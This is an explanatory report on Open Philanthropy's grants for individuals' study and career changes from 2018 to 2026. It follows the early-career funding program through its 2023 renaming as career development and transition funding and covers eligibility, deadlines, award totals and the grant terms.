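# Open Philanthropy's early-career funding program and its renaming as career development and transition funding, 2020 to 2026

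## Open Philanthropy's grants to individuals before 2020

Career development and transition funding is a grant program that pays individuals to study, train or change jobs so they can work on reducing global catastrophic risks. The US grantmaker Open Philanthropy launched it in 2020 as early-career funding for people interested in improving the long-term future, and had given it its current name by December 2023. The program mainly pays for degrees, which Open Philanthropy had already done since 2018 through a handful of smaller schemes for biosecurity, AI policy and machine learning.

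### The funder

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends the most cost-effective ones, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017), but most of its money continued to come from Good Ventures. When Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving 2025). In a press release the same day, it described its past as "working primarily with one philanthropic partner". Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, so Open Philanthropy's staff looked for grants, examined them and "recommended" them, the term used on most of its grant pages.

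Before 2020, Open Philanthropy usually funded organisations, and 2019 was a typical year. *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, by co-founder Holden Karnofsky, reports that Open Philanthropy recommended over $200 million and handled 311 grants that year. The recipients it highlights are research institutes, advocacy groups, university centres and companies, and the only individuals are a class of doctoral students in machine learning.

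Karnofsky also divided the giving into "near-termist" and "long-termist" categories, and the grants to individuals were mostly long-termist. Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the very long-run future is a key moral priority. Its defenders argue that anything that permanently changes humanity's prospects matters enormously because far more people may live in the future than are alive today. Karnofsky thought it "reasonably likely" that long-termist giving would eventually take more than half of the available capital.

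In practice, most of this giving went towards reducing global catastrophic risks, which are risks of worldwide harm, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over advanced AI. This goal overlaps so much with longtermism that the Open Philanthropy team responsible for it used to be called the Longtermism team. The two ideas are still separate, because someone who cares only about people now alive also has good reason to fear a pandemic that could kill a large share of them.

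### Why a grantmaker would pay for a degree

Open Philanthropy had plenty of money for these risks but thought that suitable people were scarce. Claire Zabel, the program officer behind several of the early awards, later led a team that aimed to increase the number of people "motivated and well-positioned" to work on longtermist projects (Zabel, 2022, *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team*). ("EA" is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it.) In the same post, Zabel argued that these people's time was scarcer than money. The post dates from 2022, and this view may have been less settled when the first scholarships were awarded.

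The shortage was of people who shared Open Philanthropy's focus. Biosecurity already had many experts. In *Open Philanthropy Project Biosecurity Update (2018)*, a talk at an effective altruism conference, Zabel (2018) guessed that far more people and dollars went to biosecurity than to AI safety, but asked how much of that work was relevant to the worst cases, the biological events that could derail or destroy civilisation. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* similarly says that relatively few people in AI governance shared the funder's focus on "transformative AI", which it defined as software with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution.

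A funder can address that problem by trying to interest established experts in the extreme cases, or by finding people who already worry about those cases and helping them become experts. Scholarships mostly do the second. They give recipients career capital, meaning the skills, credentials, contacts and savings that put a person in a better position for later work. A 23-year-old who is alarmed by engineered pandemics may have little to offer a government biosecurity office, but would have much more to offer with a doctorate, a summer in a laboratory and a supervisor's recommendation. The program later adopted the term, and Open Philanthropy's *Career development and transition funding* lists graduate study, unpaid internships, independent study and periods of career exploration among the ways to build career capital.

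In the 2018 talk, Zabel described a more modest aim for the biosecurity awards, which was to help people who shared Open Philanthropy's view of the problem enter the field more easily, perhaps sooner, and with less financial pressure on their time. Applicants' motives therefore counted alongside their ability. This makes sense if the concern is what experts choose to work on, since a microbiology degree leads to many jobs unrelated to catastrophic risk.

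Zabel also expressed doubts on stage, saying that Open Philanthropy did not know how much a lack of money held people back. If a student would have taken the same degree anyway, a scholarship provides some comfort and perhaps some free time but doesn't add anyone to the field. I expect this to be a bigger problem for science doctorates, which in the United States usually come with a stipend, than for master's degrees and unpaid internships, which usually don't.

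The other doubt was that young people might read a scholarship as a strong endorsement of the route it paid for. Zabel did not think anyone yet understood careers in this area of biosecurity well enough to endorse a particular route.

### The biosecurity awards

The biosecurity scheme began with a public call for applications, which led to Open Philanthropy's *Early-Career Funding for Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* award in May 2018. The award totaled about $570,000 over three years, including $55,000 added in October 2018, and supported five interns, master's students and PhD students. The average was $114,000 per person, though interns and doctoral students presumably received very different sums. Open Philanthropy called the total an estimate because future tuition fees and exchange rates were uncertain. Zabel was the "grant investigator", the staff member who examines a proposed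 grant.

In the talk that year, Zabel spoke of six successful applicants, one of whom was still deciding whether to accept. The grant page lists five, so that applicant probably declined. Zabel also said that Open Philanthropy had not decided whether to run the scheme again, and asked the audience whether people would find it useful.

The terms of a later round, in 2022, give some idea of what the money paid for. The scheme was then called *Biosecurity Scholarships*, and the general program later absorbed it. According to those terms, past recipients had taken internships at think tanks, spent a summer doing research in an academic laboratory, or carried out an independent project that could inform the creation of a new biosecurity organisation. The model for graduate study was the health security track of the Johns Hopkins doctoral program, where students take part in research at the university's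 Center for Health Security.

This mixture fits the advice Zabel gave in 2018. Zabel called an internship "a pretty costly but hopefully effective way" for someone to find out whether the work suited them. Zabel also suggested that people at the very start of their careers might do well to begin with science, because moving from technical work into policy seemed easier than the reverse.

Open Philanthropy repeated the scheme with a second round, labelled 2019–2020, which has an award date of July 2020 and was more than twice the size of the first. Good Ventures' *Early-Career Funding for Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* gives the total as $1,357,237, after a revision in July 2023, while Open Philanthropy's website listed $1,402,330. The difference of about $45,000 may only reflect tuition estimates that staff revised at different times. Good Ventures does not give the number of recipients,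 so the growth could reflect more people, longer degrees or more expensive universities.

### AI policy and machine learning

By the time of that second round, Open Philanthropy had a parallel scheme for AI policy. Open Philanthropy (2019) said in a newsletter of 10 October 2019 that it was funding "study and training related to AI policy careers". Open Philanthropy's *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers* lists the resulting award as $593,540, made in March 2020, with Luke Muehlhauser as investigator. Good Ventures' *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers* gives the original total as $594,240, before $700 was returned in September 2020.

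The support was for people who wanted to "pursue and explore" such careers, so applicants did not need to have chosen one. A few other offers were still open when Open Philanthropy published the award, some because the applicants did not yet know whether they would get into graduate school. It is unclear whether the published total includes those who accepted later.

Open Philanthropy described scholarships of this kind as field-building, a way to find and support capable people who wanted AI to turn out well. It later listed the 37 grants it had made since 2015 at least partly for their effect on AI governance. Nearly all were to universities, think tanks and other organisations, and the scholarships were a single entry.

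Open Philanthropy funded doctoral students in machine learning through a separate, better-funded program, the *Open Phil AI Fellowship*. It started in May 2018 with about $1,245,000 over five years for seven people, chosen from more than 180 applicants. Open Philanthropy recommended about $2,325,000 for the 2019 class of eight and about $2,300,000 for the 2020 class of ten, which was chosen from more than 380 applicants. Each fellow received tuition and fees, a stipend of $40,000 a year and $10,000 a year for research costs, according to Rutgers GradFund's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, a listing for graduate students.

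The fellowship differed somewhat from the other two schemes because it was more a way to interest experts in AI's long-term effects than to train people already worried about them. Several members of the first class were well established and hardly needed help to enter machine learning. One was a research scientist at DeepMind, and another had created Libratus, the first AI to defeat top human players at no-limit poker. Open Philanthropy wanted the fellows to make the long-term effects of AI "a central focus of their research", and planned gatherings once or twice a year so that they would get to know one another.

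One grant from the same period funded the kind of career change that "transition" refers to in the program's later name. In June 2018, Open Philanthropy gave $150,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, for a retraining project (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2018). The institute planned to pay stipends to programmers and other technical people so that they could leave their jobs and spend three to six months moving into AI safety. The institute chose and paid the recipients, and Open Philanthropy dealt only with the institute.

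### Who had nowhere to apply

In both the biosecurity and AI policy schemes, Open Philanthropy published a call, anyone with relevant interests could apply, and the money funded an individual's plans instead of an organisation's budget. The 2022 biosecurity terms covered graduate students' tuition plus a living and travel stipend. On its pages for the earlier biosecurity rounds and the AI policy awards, Open Philanthropy described the funding only as "flexible support", but it is reasonable to guess that graduate students were offered the same package.

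Both calls were also limited to particular fields. A philosopher who wanted to study our obligations to future generations, an economist interested in very long-run growth, or a historian of nuclear close calls might have shared all of Open Philanthropy's concerns and still fit neither call nor the machine learning fellowship. So might a student who cared about the long-term future but had not yet chosen a field. Open Philanthropy did not describe this as a gap when it announced the awards; this report infers it from who could apply.

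Open Philanthropy staff also sometimes funded people outside the open calls. In 2018 they recommended about $159,000 over two years for the studies of two AI researchers. In September 2019, *EA Scholarships* provided $49,676 for students whose studies or interests related to effective altruism. The largest of these awards, *Global Catastrophic Risks Scholarships* of 2019, supported one person's four-year PhD at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It totaled about $547,800, including later additions for self-study and pandemic preparedness projects. Open Philanthropy presented the award as part of an effort to support early-career researchers interested in global catastrophic risks, with no restriction to one field.

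So Open Philanthropy was willing to fund such people before 2020, but it was hard to reach. The descriptions of these three awards don't mention a call for applications, and a student whom the staff had never met would have had no obvious way to ask for money. The calls that did exist were open only for limited periods, and in 2018 even a future biosecurity researcher could not count on a second round.

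The situation had changed by 2022. In its biosecurity terms that year, Open Philanthropy told readers who cared about the very long-run future but were not mainly interested in biological risk to apply to its program for individuals interested in improving the long-term future.

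## The early-career program from 2020 to 2022

The program that Open Philanthropy recommended to those readers had opened in 2020 under the title "early-career funding for individuals interested in improving the long-term future". It let philosophers, economists and undecided students apply for funding, as biosecurity and AI policy students already could.

### Who could apply

Open Philanthropy offered support "primarily in the form of funding for graduate study" in the first line of its original program page, *Early-career funding for individuals interested in improving the long-term future*. It would also fund "other types of one-off career capital-building activities", presumably including internships and independent projects like those the biosecurity scheme supported. "One-off" seems to have meant that the activity had an end date, so a student could ask for funding for a master's degree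 or a summer placement but not for a permanent salary.

Applicants had to be early in their careers and want work that would "help improve the long-term future". In a footnote to a later version of the page, Open Philanthropy defined this as positively affecting the path of civilisation "over millions of years or even longer timeframes". It gave preventing human extinction as one way to do that and allowed that there might be others. The 2020 page has a footnote that starts with the same words, so the definition probably dates from the launch.

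Applicants had to explain how a degree in public policy, for example, could lead to a job, and how that job could affect a risk or institution that might shape the distant future. They could not prove this, so staff had to judge whether the explanation was plausible. Applicants to this program had to make the whole case themselves, whereas in the biosecurity and AI policy schemes the choice of field had already settled part of the question.

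Open Philanthropy invited a new round of applications in 2021 in *Open Philanthropy's Early-Career Funding for Individuals Interested in Improving the Long-Term Future*. The only restriction on subject was that anyone who qualified for its existing scheme for careers in biosecurity and pandemic preparedness had to apply only to that scheme.

The description did not define "early-career". *Open Philanthropy*, a wiki article on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, paraphrased it as "young individuals", though older people can also be early in a career. A 40-year-old engineer starting again in AI policy, for example, could reasonably have read the program's title as a reason not to apply.

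### The launch date

Open Philanthropy later wrote in *Updates to Open Phil's career development and transition funding program* that it launched the program in 2020, originally to fund graduate study. The EA Forum wiki cites the original program page with the date 31 August 2020, and *EA Updates for September 2020* (Nash, 2020), posted on 1 October, included the program among its new items. The end of August is therefore a good estimate for the launch, although the exact day depends on a single citation.

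The 2026 program page of Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy now calls itself, conflicts with this. According to its profile of Cecil Abungu, a legal researcher who later took up a doctorate at Cambridge, Abungu received a first grant from the program in "early 2020", at least half a year before the program seems to have existed.

The grant funded Abungu's year-long move from constitutional law into AI governance. Abungu spent six months at the Legal Priorities Project, a legal research organisation, and six months with a team at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. The six months at the Legal Priorities Project make the early date harder to accept, because Nash reported in the same October 2020 round-up that the organisation "has been set up". A year that began in early 2020 could have included six months there only if Abungu went to Cambridge first and joined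 the new organisation around the time it started, but the profile lists the Legal Priorities Project first.

The profile's date may be off by a year. A grant in early 2021 would match the program's first published award, dated February 2021. It would also fit the timing of Abungu's second grant, which came in late 2021 and supported the doctorate.

The money may instead have come from another scheme, such as the AI policy scholarships Open Philanthropy awarded in March 2020, which were meant for people like a constitutional lawyer moving into AI governance. Coefficient Giving might later have counted such a grant as part of the general program. It did apply labels retrospectively, since it calls both of Abungu's grants "CDTF" grants and that name did not exist until about 2023. Neither explanation would put the program's launch before August 2020.

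### The application deadline

Open Philanthropy announced the second round in 2021, after the first had closed. In the current version of the announcement, applications are open "until further notice". Open Philanthropy must have added those words later, because the comments underneath show that the round originally had a deadline of 21 January 2022.

The comments also show that biosecurity students temporarily had no program to apply to. The biosecurity scheme was closed, and students who qualified for it could not apply to the general program. Bastian Stern, who answered questions about the early-career program for Open Philanthropy, told one student that plans for the biosecurity scheme were "somewhat in flux" and that it would probably take applications from the autumn of 2021. The scheme later reopened, with a deadline of 1 January 2022.

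Another commenter asked whether there was a strong reason for the general program to close in January. The commenter knew the calendar for economics, where graduate schools send out decisions and funding offers in February and March. In January, students don't yet know whether they will get full funding and not need a scholarship, or get little or no funding and perhaps need one badly.

This objection is serious because Open Philanthropy already worried about paying for degrees students would have taken anyway. Its later terms include a preference for applicants who cannot find enough money elsewhere, and university funding offers are the best evidence of whether they can. With a January deadline, staff had to collect applications before those offers arrived, and students who would turn out to be fully funded had to apply just in case.

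Stern replied that the deadline was chosen to allow enough time to process applications. Many candidates apply very close to a deadline, and prospective graduate students must usually accept a university's offer by mid-April. A mid-March deadline would have left about four weeks to handle the rush, when the relevant staff were going to be busy anyway. Stern agreed that the earlier date had the cost the commenter described. Students who learned in February or March that they needed money could consider the Long-Term Future Fund, a separate fund with similar aims.

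I think both of them were right, and the problem was having a single closing date. If it was late enough for students to know what they needed, staff didn't have time to read everything that came in at the last minute.

Open Philanthropy then extended the deadline to 1 June 2022. Stern wrote in the announcement that staff were already assessing applications as they arrived, and that the program might eventually stay open indefinitely instead of opening and closing each year. Stern later added that Open Philanthropy had removed the deadline.

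The June date largely met the January objection, though Stern did not present either change as an answer to it. A student who received a poor funding offer in early March could now apply the same week. The student still needed a decision by mid-April, so the processing problem remained, but it was probably easier to manage because applicants had less reason to apply all at once without a closing date.

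### The first two awards

Open Philanthropy published the grants as yearly totals, without naming recipients or saying how many there were. According to Open Philanthropy's *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future*, the February 2021 award came to about $1,766,373 over two years, with Stern as grant investigator. The February 2022 award was about $4.8 million, roughly 2.7 times as much, also over two years. More recipients, more expensive universities or longer courses could each explain the growth, but the totals alone don't show which did.

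Most master's degrees can be finished in two years, but almost no doctorate can, so in these rounds the program either paid mainly for shorter courses or supported doctoral students for only part of their studies.

For the 2021 award, Good Ventures gives the same figure as Open Philanthropy, to the dollar. The 2022 award has at least three published totals:

| Where the figure appears | Total for the February 2022 award |
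|---|---|
| Good Ventures' *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future* | $4,783,000 |
| Open Philanthropy, copy from April 2024 | $4,877,344 |
| Open Philanthropy, version from 2025 | $4,830,145 |

All three figures come with the same caveat about tuition and exchange rates as the first biosecurity award, and staff might update the total as costs became final. When a student starts a two-year course in Britain, the university may not have set the second year's fees yet, and the grant's cost in dollars changes with the exchange rate until the last payment. The highest and lowest figures differ by $94,344, or about 2 percent, which is the sort of difference these changes would produce. The Good Ventures figure is probably the oldest, since it is a round number, and the total then seems to have risen and partly fallen back.

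At least one revision was larger. In the October 2020 round-up, Nash listed $987,000 for early-career biosecurity funding, apparently for the second biosecurity round. Open Philanthropy's website later listed about $1.4 million for that round, 42 percent more. Tuition and exchange rates are unlikely to explain a rise that large, so staff may also have added recipients or extended grants after first publishing the total.

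What the 2022 total covers is similarly unclear. The award is dated February, but applications stayed open until at least June, so the total may include only the decisions staff had made by February, or staff may have added later ones under the same heading.

### Why the team wanted open calls

The program belonged to Zabel's movement-building team. Zabel had taken over movement building in early 2019 from Nick Beckstead, who had worked on it part-time. Stern and Eli Rose joined the team in 2020, the year the program opened, and Asya Bergal joined in 2021. In the early-2022 update, Zabel reported that the team had committed about $17 million in 2019, $26 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021.

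Those figures cover all the team's grants, most of which were unrelated to this program. The team's four people were responsible for $60 million of grants, and the February 2021 scholarships were about 3 percent of that year's commitments.

Zabel wrote that the team's main question had earlier been whether a proposed grant met its "bar", meaning whether it was a better use of longtermist money than the last thing that money would otherwise pay for. By 2022 the team spent less time on that question and more on creating new ways for people to ask for money.

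Zabel gave several reasons. The staff now knew many of their regular grantees well, and a grantmaker usually learns much less from the fifth evaluation of an organisation than from the first. Research, some of it unpublished, suggested that earlier grants had mostly drawn in promising people at a reasonable rate. The money available for longtermist work had also risen substantially, which lowered the bar for funding. If most proposals were going to clear it, spending more time checking them would rarely change a decision, and staff could use that time to find things to fund that nobody had proposed yet.

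This led the team to prefer what Zabel called "time-effectiveness" over "cost-effectiveness". For its open calls, which Zabel said included the early-career funding, the team began to ask how much good longtermist work a program would produce per hour of effort instead of per dollar. It counted only the hours of grantmakers and grantees who shared its aims.

Zabel compared scholarship programs with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers. A grant to 80,000 Hours helps pay for advisers, who spend their time talking to people about more useful work. A scholarship program aims at the same result but uses money "directly", by making the useful career easier to afford and more attractive. Zabel thought that scholarship programs generally achieve less per dollar. They could still be worth running because they use so little of the scarcer resource.

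Some invented numbers show how the ranking can flip. Suppose $100,000 spent on career advice does twice as much good as $100,000 of scholarships, but takes 300 hours of skilled people's time instead of 100. Advice is then better per dollar, but scholarships do 50% more good per hour. The right measure depends on whether the funder would run out of money or time first, and Zabel thought it would be time. Ideally the team would have counted both, but it had no exchange rate between hours and dollars that it trusted, so Zabel described the focus on hours as a rule of thumb.

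The argument is reasonable but hard to check. Zabel did not publish an estimate of how many hours the early-career program took or what its recipients went on to do, and in early 2022 most of them would still have been studying. The encouraging research was about the team's earlier grants. Scholarships also take work, since somebody has to read the applications, and Stern had defended the January deadline on the grounds that there were too few people to read them quickly.

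The 2022 argument also can't be assumed to explain the 2020 launch, because Zabel described a gradual change of mind and listed being too slow to prioritize time over cost per dollar among the team's mistakes. The program may have begun simply because the earlier scholarships left so many people out. The new way of thinking does fit what happened next, when the award total nearly tripled and the program dropped its deadline.

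Zabel warned against reading too much into growth of that kind. Even among grants good enough to fund, Zabel thought the best tenth did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the worst tenth. Zabel also worried that the team would drift towards projects with impressive figures, such as programs with very large numbers of recipients, and away from more targeted help for a few exceptionally promising people.

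## The new name and the wider eligibility of 2023

On 28 November 2023, Bastian Stern announced on the EA Forum that Open Philanthropy had renamed its early-career program "career development and transition funding". It now explicitly accepted people later in their careers, and its page listed many activities besides degrees. The program had also absorbed the Biosecurity Scholarship.

Open Philanthropy probably began using the new name a little before the announcement. It used the name and called the program "revamped" on a page advertising jobs with a deadline of 27 November. The name also appears in the terms of a fellowship whose applications closed on 14 September. Staff could have edited either page afterwards, so the exact date of the renaming is uncertain.

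### Later-career applicants

The clearest policy change in the announcement is the opening of the program to later-career people. On the renamed program's page, Open Philanthropy invites applications from people at any career stage, whether they already work on global catastrophic risks, want to switch from other work, or are just starting out.

Stern wrote that the program would now "explicitly" include later-career people, which leaves open whether staff had already funded some of them. The announcement gives no figures for later-career recipients before or after the change, so it is hard to tell how much the mix of recipients shifted.

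Stern didn't explain why Open Philanthropy wanted these applicants, but the job page suggests a reason. Claire Zabel's team was hiring a chief of staff, who would tell people capable of leading important projects about the revamped program. The team could then fund these people, introduce them to others and help them change careers. Open Philanthropy hoped this would make it more likely that team leads at top AI labs and policy organisations had the skills and experience to help avert existential catastrophes. A program for students could do this only slowly, since someone starting a master's degree is unlikely to lead a team for some years.

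Open Philanthropy had a similar shortage on its own staff. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, chief executive Alexander Berger wrote that its grantmaking on global catastrophic risks had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the program staff had only doubled (Berger, 2024). He worried that new hires would be mostly junior. Part of the difficulty was that other funders had long neglected these risks, so there were fewer professionals to recruit. A field with few experienced people has an obvious reason to recruit them from other fields, though Berger wasn't writing about the career program.

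The timing also made sense because public interest in AI had surged after the release of ChatGPT, and some of the people who began to take the risks of AI seriously in 2023 must have been ten or twenty years into their careers.

### Activities besides degrees

The longer list of activities mostly described what the program already did. Stern wrote that Open Philanthropy was already funding proposals other than graduate study, as the 2020 terms had allowed. Its view of graduate study had not changed, and it expected a large share of the grants to still fund degrees.

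The new terms list unpaid internships, postdocs, online courses, professional certifications, independent study, and time spent exploring or changing careers. Open Philanthropy also gives ten examples of people it might fund. Three want to take degrees, one in machine learning, one in law or public policy, and one in journalism. Another wants to do an unpaid internship. The other six want between three months and a year to study independently or look into a new career. One of these six is a recent physics PhD who would spend six months on a self-guided machine learning course and projects in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models.

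Degrees are a small part of that list, but the examples only show what staff would consider, so they don't contradict Stern's forecast. The job page somewhat supports Stern's account of past practice. Open Philanthropy wrote there that the team's grants included "hundreds of smaller grants to support individual career transitions", though it didn't say how many came from this program.

The new description could still change who applied. One of its ten examples is a software engineer who needs three months to earn information security certificates. Such an engineer might not have guessed from the old description that a program "primarily" for graduate study would pay for this.

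At about the same time, in September 2023, Open Philanthropy closed a related program, the Century Fellowship, to applications. According to Open Philanthropy's *The Century Fellowship*, the program gave people early in their careers at least $100,000 a year for two years to pursue whatever they thought would do the most good. Open Philanthropy closed it because it had come to prefer shorter grants, or grants for specific activities, in almost all cases. It planned to keep supporting early-career people through its other programs. The renamed program offered such grants, and someone without a fixed plan could still ask for funding to explore for a few months.

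### The end of the Biosecurity Scholarship

The last round of the Biosecurity Scholarship closed on 11 October 2022, and Open Philanthropy expected to answer applicants by 22 November. According to Open Philanthropy, the resulting award was about $352,312, which was 84 percent less than the award of about $2,144,789 for the 2021 round.

Open Philanthropy had predicted it would fund only a small number of applications, but it did not explain the fall. Money was tighter by then. Berger reports that Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by roughly half during 2022. Late that year the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and with it the FTX Future Fund, another large funder of work on catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy then raised its bar for grants in this area. The round may also have attracted fewer strong applicants, or applicants whose plans needed less money.

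No further round followed, so biosecurity students had gone more than a year without their own scheme when Stern announced the merger. Stern told them to apply to the renamed program "for the time being" and said Open Philanthropy might separate the scholarship again later.

These applicants mainly gained the ability to apply at any time. Someone who heard about an internship in March no longer had to hope for a new round in the autumn. Decisions were not necessarily faster, since the 2022 round allowed exactly six weeks between the deadline and the expected reply, and Open Philanthropy also aims to review applications to the renamed program within six weeks.

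The merger also widened eligibility. The scholarship was for people early in their careers, and mainly for those whose "chief interest" was how biological catastrophe could affect the very long-run future. A mid-career virologist who feared a pandemic mostly because of the people it would kill this century was a poor match on both counts. The renamed program is open to people at any career stage who want to reduce catastrophic risk, whether or not their main concern is the very long-run future.

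The change also brought some losses. The scholarship gave graduate students a standard package of tuition and stipends, and required a budget only from people with other kinds of project. The renamed program requires an approximate budget from every applicant, and its page describes no standard package. The scholarship also had a category for research projects in biosecurity, whereas applicants must now explain how an activity will help them enter or move into a useful career. A scientist with a valuable project but no need for a career change may find it harder to make a case for funding.

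### From the long-term future to catastrophic risks

The program's stated aim also changed, though Stern did not list this among the main updates. In 2020 the program was for people who wanted careers that "help improve the long-term future". Since the renaming it has been for people whose careers could reduce global catastrophic risks "or otherwise improve the long-term future". Open Philanthropy says it is especially interested in risks from advanced AI and global catastrophic biological risks.

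The words "or otherwise" preserve the old aim, so an economist who studies very long-run growth can still apply. But applicants who want to prevent an engineered pandemic no longer have to present their plans in terms of the distant future.

Open Philanthropy made the same shift in its grant records. It placed the program's February 2021 award under work to grow "the community of people working to improve the long-run future". For later grants under the new name, it refers instead to a community "focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". But in a list of funding options that was online in July 2025, it still described the program as helping people "improve the long-term future".

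Zabel's team, which ran the program, changed its name in the same direction. In March 2022 Zabel called it the Longtermist Effective Altruism Movement-Building team. It was later renamed Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism), and by autumn 2023 it was Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. "Capacity building" here means increasing the number of people who work on these risks and helping them do that work well.

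In 2023, Open Philanthropy renamed the wider portfolio that included the team from "Longtermism" to "Global Catastrophic Risks". Berger explained that AI and biological risks aren't only long-term issues, because both could threaten many people in the near future. This reason would apply equally well to the team and the program, but Berger gave it only for the portfolio, and Stern did not connect the program's new wording with either change.

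Some effective altruists suspected another motive. Tom Barnes, writing on the EA Forum, described the team's new name as part of a general move away from longtermism and guessed that worries about public relations were behind almost all of it. Barnes thought the change would probably attract more people and money, but had two main objections. The first was that the new term hides a distinction that matters enormously to longtermists. Humanity may recover from a catastrophe that kills 99 percent of people and still have a long future, but not from one that kills everyone. The second was that it is somewhat deceptive to recruit people with one reason while acting on another.

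A reply that appears to be Zabel's says that the shift "isn't mostly a PR thing for me". The writer had drafted the case for it in summer 2022, after noticing that many people doing outreach cared mainly about AI or catastrophic risk but used vocabulary that described those concerns less well. The writer had also come to expect advanced AI sooner, which strengthened the case for talking about the risks directly. The reply defends the change in vocabulary generally but doesn't explain the team's name.

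Another commenter, who works on technical AI safety and is not a longtermist, answered the charge of deception more directly, saying that catastrophic risk is the actual reason such people do the work and that the new term includes them. That seems right for the career program, whose new wording covers people motivated by either longtermism or catastrophic risk.

### The old and new terms compared

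| | Early-career funding, 2020–2022 | Career development and transition funding, from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Career stage | Early | Any |
| Activities | Mainly graduate study; other one-off activities possible | Graduate study, internships, independent study, exploration, postdocs, certifications, courses and others |
| Aim | Improve the long-term future | Reduce global catastrophic risks or otherwise improve the long-term future |
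| Biosecurity applicants | Had to use the separate scholarship if eligible for it | Apply here |
| Closing date | Yes at first, later removed | None |

Almost nothing changed for final-year undergraduates who want to do a machine learning PhD so they can work on AI safety. This kind of student was the typical applicant in 2020 and is the first of the ten examples on the renamed page. A university's funding offer could still count against the student, but Open Philanthropy makes an exception for offers with significant restrictions, such as heavy teaching duties or limits on the research topic.

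A senior engineer who wants to leave an AI company and spend six months studying its risks gained much more. Under the old terms, the engineer was probably too senior and was asking for something other than the program's main offer. The new terms remove both obstacles, and the examples include a former senior machine learning engineer with this plan.

Before November 2023, someone with an unpaid internship at a biosecurity think tank was eligible for support through the Biosecurity Scholarship rather than the general program. The scholarship had already closed by February 2023, and it is unclear whether staff would have made an exception for someone offered an internship that month and considered them under the general program. From November 2023, such an intern could apply to the general program.

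### Hazell's list of wanted applicants

*AI Governance Talent Profiles We'd Like to See* (Hazell, 2023), published on 19 December, three weeks after the announcement, described twelve kinds of people who would be welcome applicants. Julian Hazell, a program associate for AI governance and policy at Open Philanthropy, had recently asked many experts in the field which skills it lacked. He also meant the list to show the wider field where those gaps were.

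Most of the twelve have an established profession. They include an information security specialist who has protected sensitive systems at a major technology company, a policy professional with years of experience in Washington, and a national security expert who knows international treaties. Others are a hardware engineer from a company such as Nvidia or TSMC, a lawyer who knows antitrust or liability law, and an economist who studies growth. One profile has few requirements beyond ten years of professional experience, good management and interpersonal skills, and an interest in policy work. None is explicitly a student, although the person suited to a career in journalism could be one.

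Open Philanthropy was also trying to hire some of the same kinds of people itself. On the job page, it had described its "dream candidates" for AI governance posts, including a hardware engineer, a machine learning researcher, an information security specialist and a seasoned Washington policy professional. All four reappear on Hazell's list in very similar words.

A career development grant may not suit everyone Hazell was looking for. A chip engineer who has just become interested in AI policy could make good use of six months of study. But Hazell also wanted an experienced academic with a plan to found and lead an AI governance institute at a leading university. The program might pay for a sabbatical to prepare for that, but the institute itself would need a much larger and longer grant. If people fitted a profile but the program was wrong for them at the time, Hazell asked them to fill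 in a short form instead.

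## The program's terms and record from 2024 to 2026

By June 2025 Open Philanthropy had recommended $7,486,651 for career development and transitions, in grants made between 2022 and 2025. No later total seems to have been published. The grant records give only a running total for the renamed program, without names or a count of recipients, so they don't show how many of the people Hazell hoped for received funding.

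### What the $7.5 million covers

This figure may not measure the same thing as the roughly $1.8 million awarded in 2021 and the $4.8 million awarded in 2022. Spread over three and a half years, $7.5 million is a little over $2 million a year. If the figures are comparable, annual funding fell by more than half from its 2022 level while the program opened to more people.

The new total goes back to 2022, when the program still had its old name, so it may include the February 2022 early-career award. If it does, less than $2.7 million remains for everything else up to June 2025. If it doesn't, the program recommended about $12.3 million between February 2022 and June 2025. The total seems more likely to exclude the award, because Open Philanthropy listed the two awards separately and would otherwise have counted the same grants twice.

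The new total may also leave out some degrees recorded elsewhere, because Open Philanthropy attached its usual warning about tuition and exchange rates to the earlier awards but not to this one. Staff may instead have dropped the warning.

The total also keeps changing. In April 2025 Open Philanthropy gave it as $6,725,013 for grants from 2022 to 2024. In June it was $761,638 higher and included grants from 2025. Some of that increase must be new grants, but staff may also have revised older ones.

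### How long a grant lasts

Mathieu Putz, who worked on the team that runs the program, described the grants in more detail on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who work on AI safety. Another user had argued that grantmakers should fund talented young safety researchers without asking so many questions. Putz mentioned the program as useful context but acknowledged that it was quite different from what the user wanted.

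According to Putz, the grants are one-off by default. Most recipients seemed to understand this, since they didn't reapply when their money ran out. When the program paid for independent research, staff sometimes told the recipient that renewal was unlikely. Most grants lasted less than a year, and grants for PhDs were the main exception Putz could think of. Putz guessed that most recipients found a paid position in under a year.

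This is a little surprising, because Stern had expected a large share of the grants to keep paying for degrees, and many master's degrees take two years. Both accounts could be right if many students took shorter courses, or if grants for study and career exploration outnumbered grants for degrees. Degrees could still use much of the money, since tuition is expensive.

By July 2025, Open Philanthropy had a policy for grants that end early, with separate rules for degrees and for everything else. Someone who takes a full-time job halfway through a period of independent study normally has to return half the money. Someone who joins a paid training program can pause the grant instead, usually for no more than six months in total.

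When a recipient takes a part-time job, Open Philanthropy extends the grant by a week for every 40 hours of paid work, without adding any money. In its example, a person with $30,000 for six months of full-time study takes a 20-hour-a-week job for the last two months. The job takes up about a month's worth of study time, which the recipient can make up in a seventh month. Otherwise, the recipient can return $5,000.

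Graduate students who finish or drop out early must also return part of their funding, as far as their university allows. They can pause the grant if they withdraw temporarily. They must report any other award of more than $1,000 for tuition or living expenses, including one that comes with a teaching or research post. Staff can make exceptions to most of these rules.

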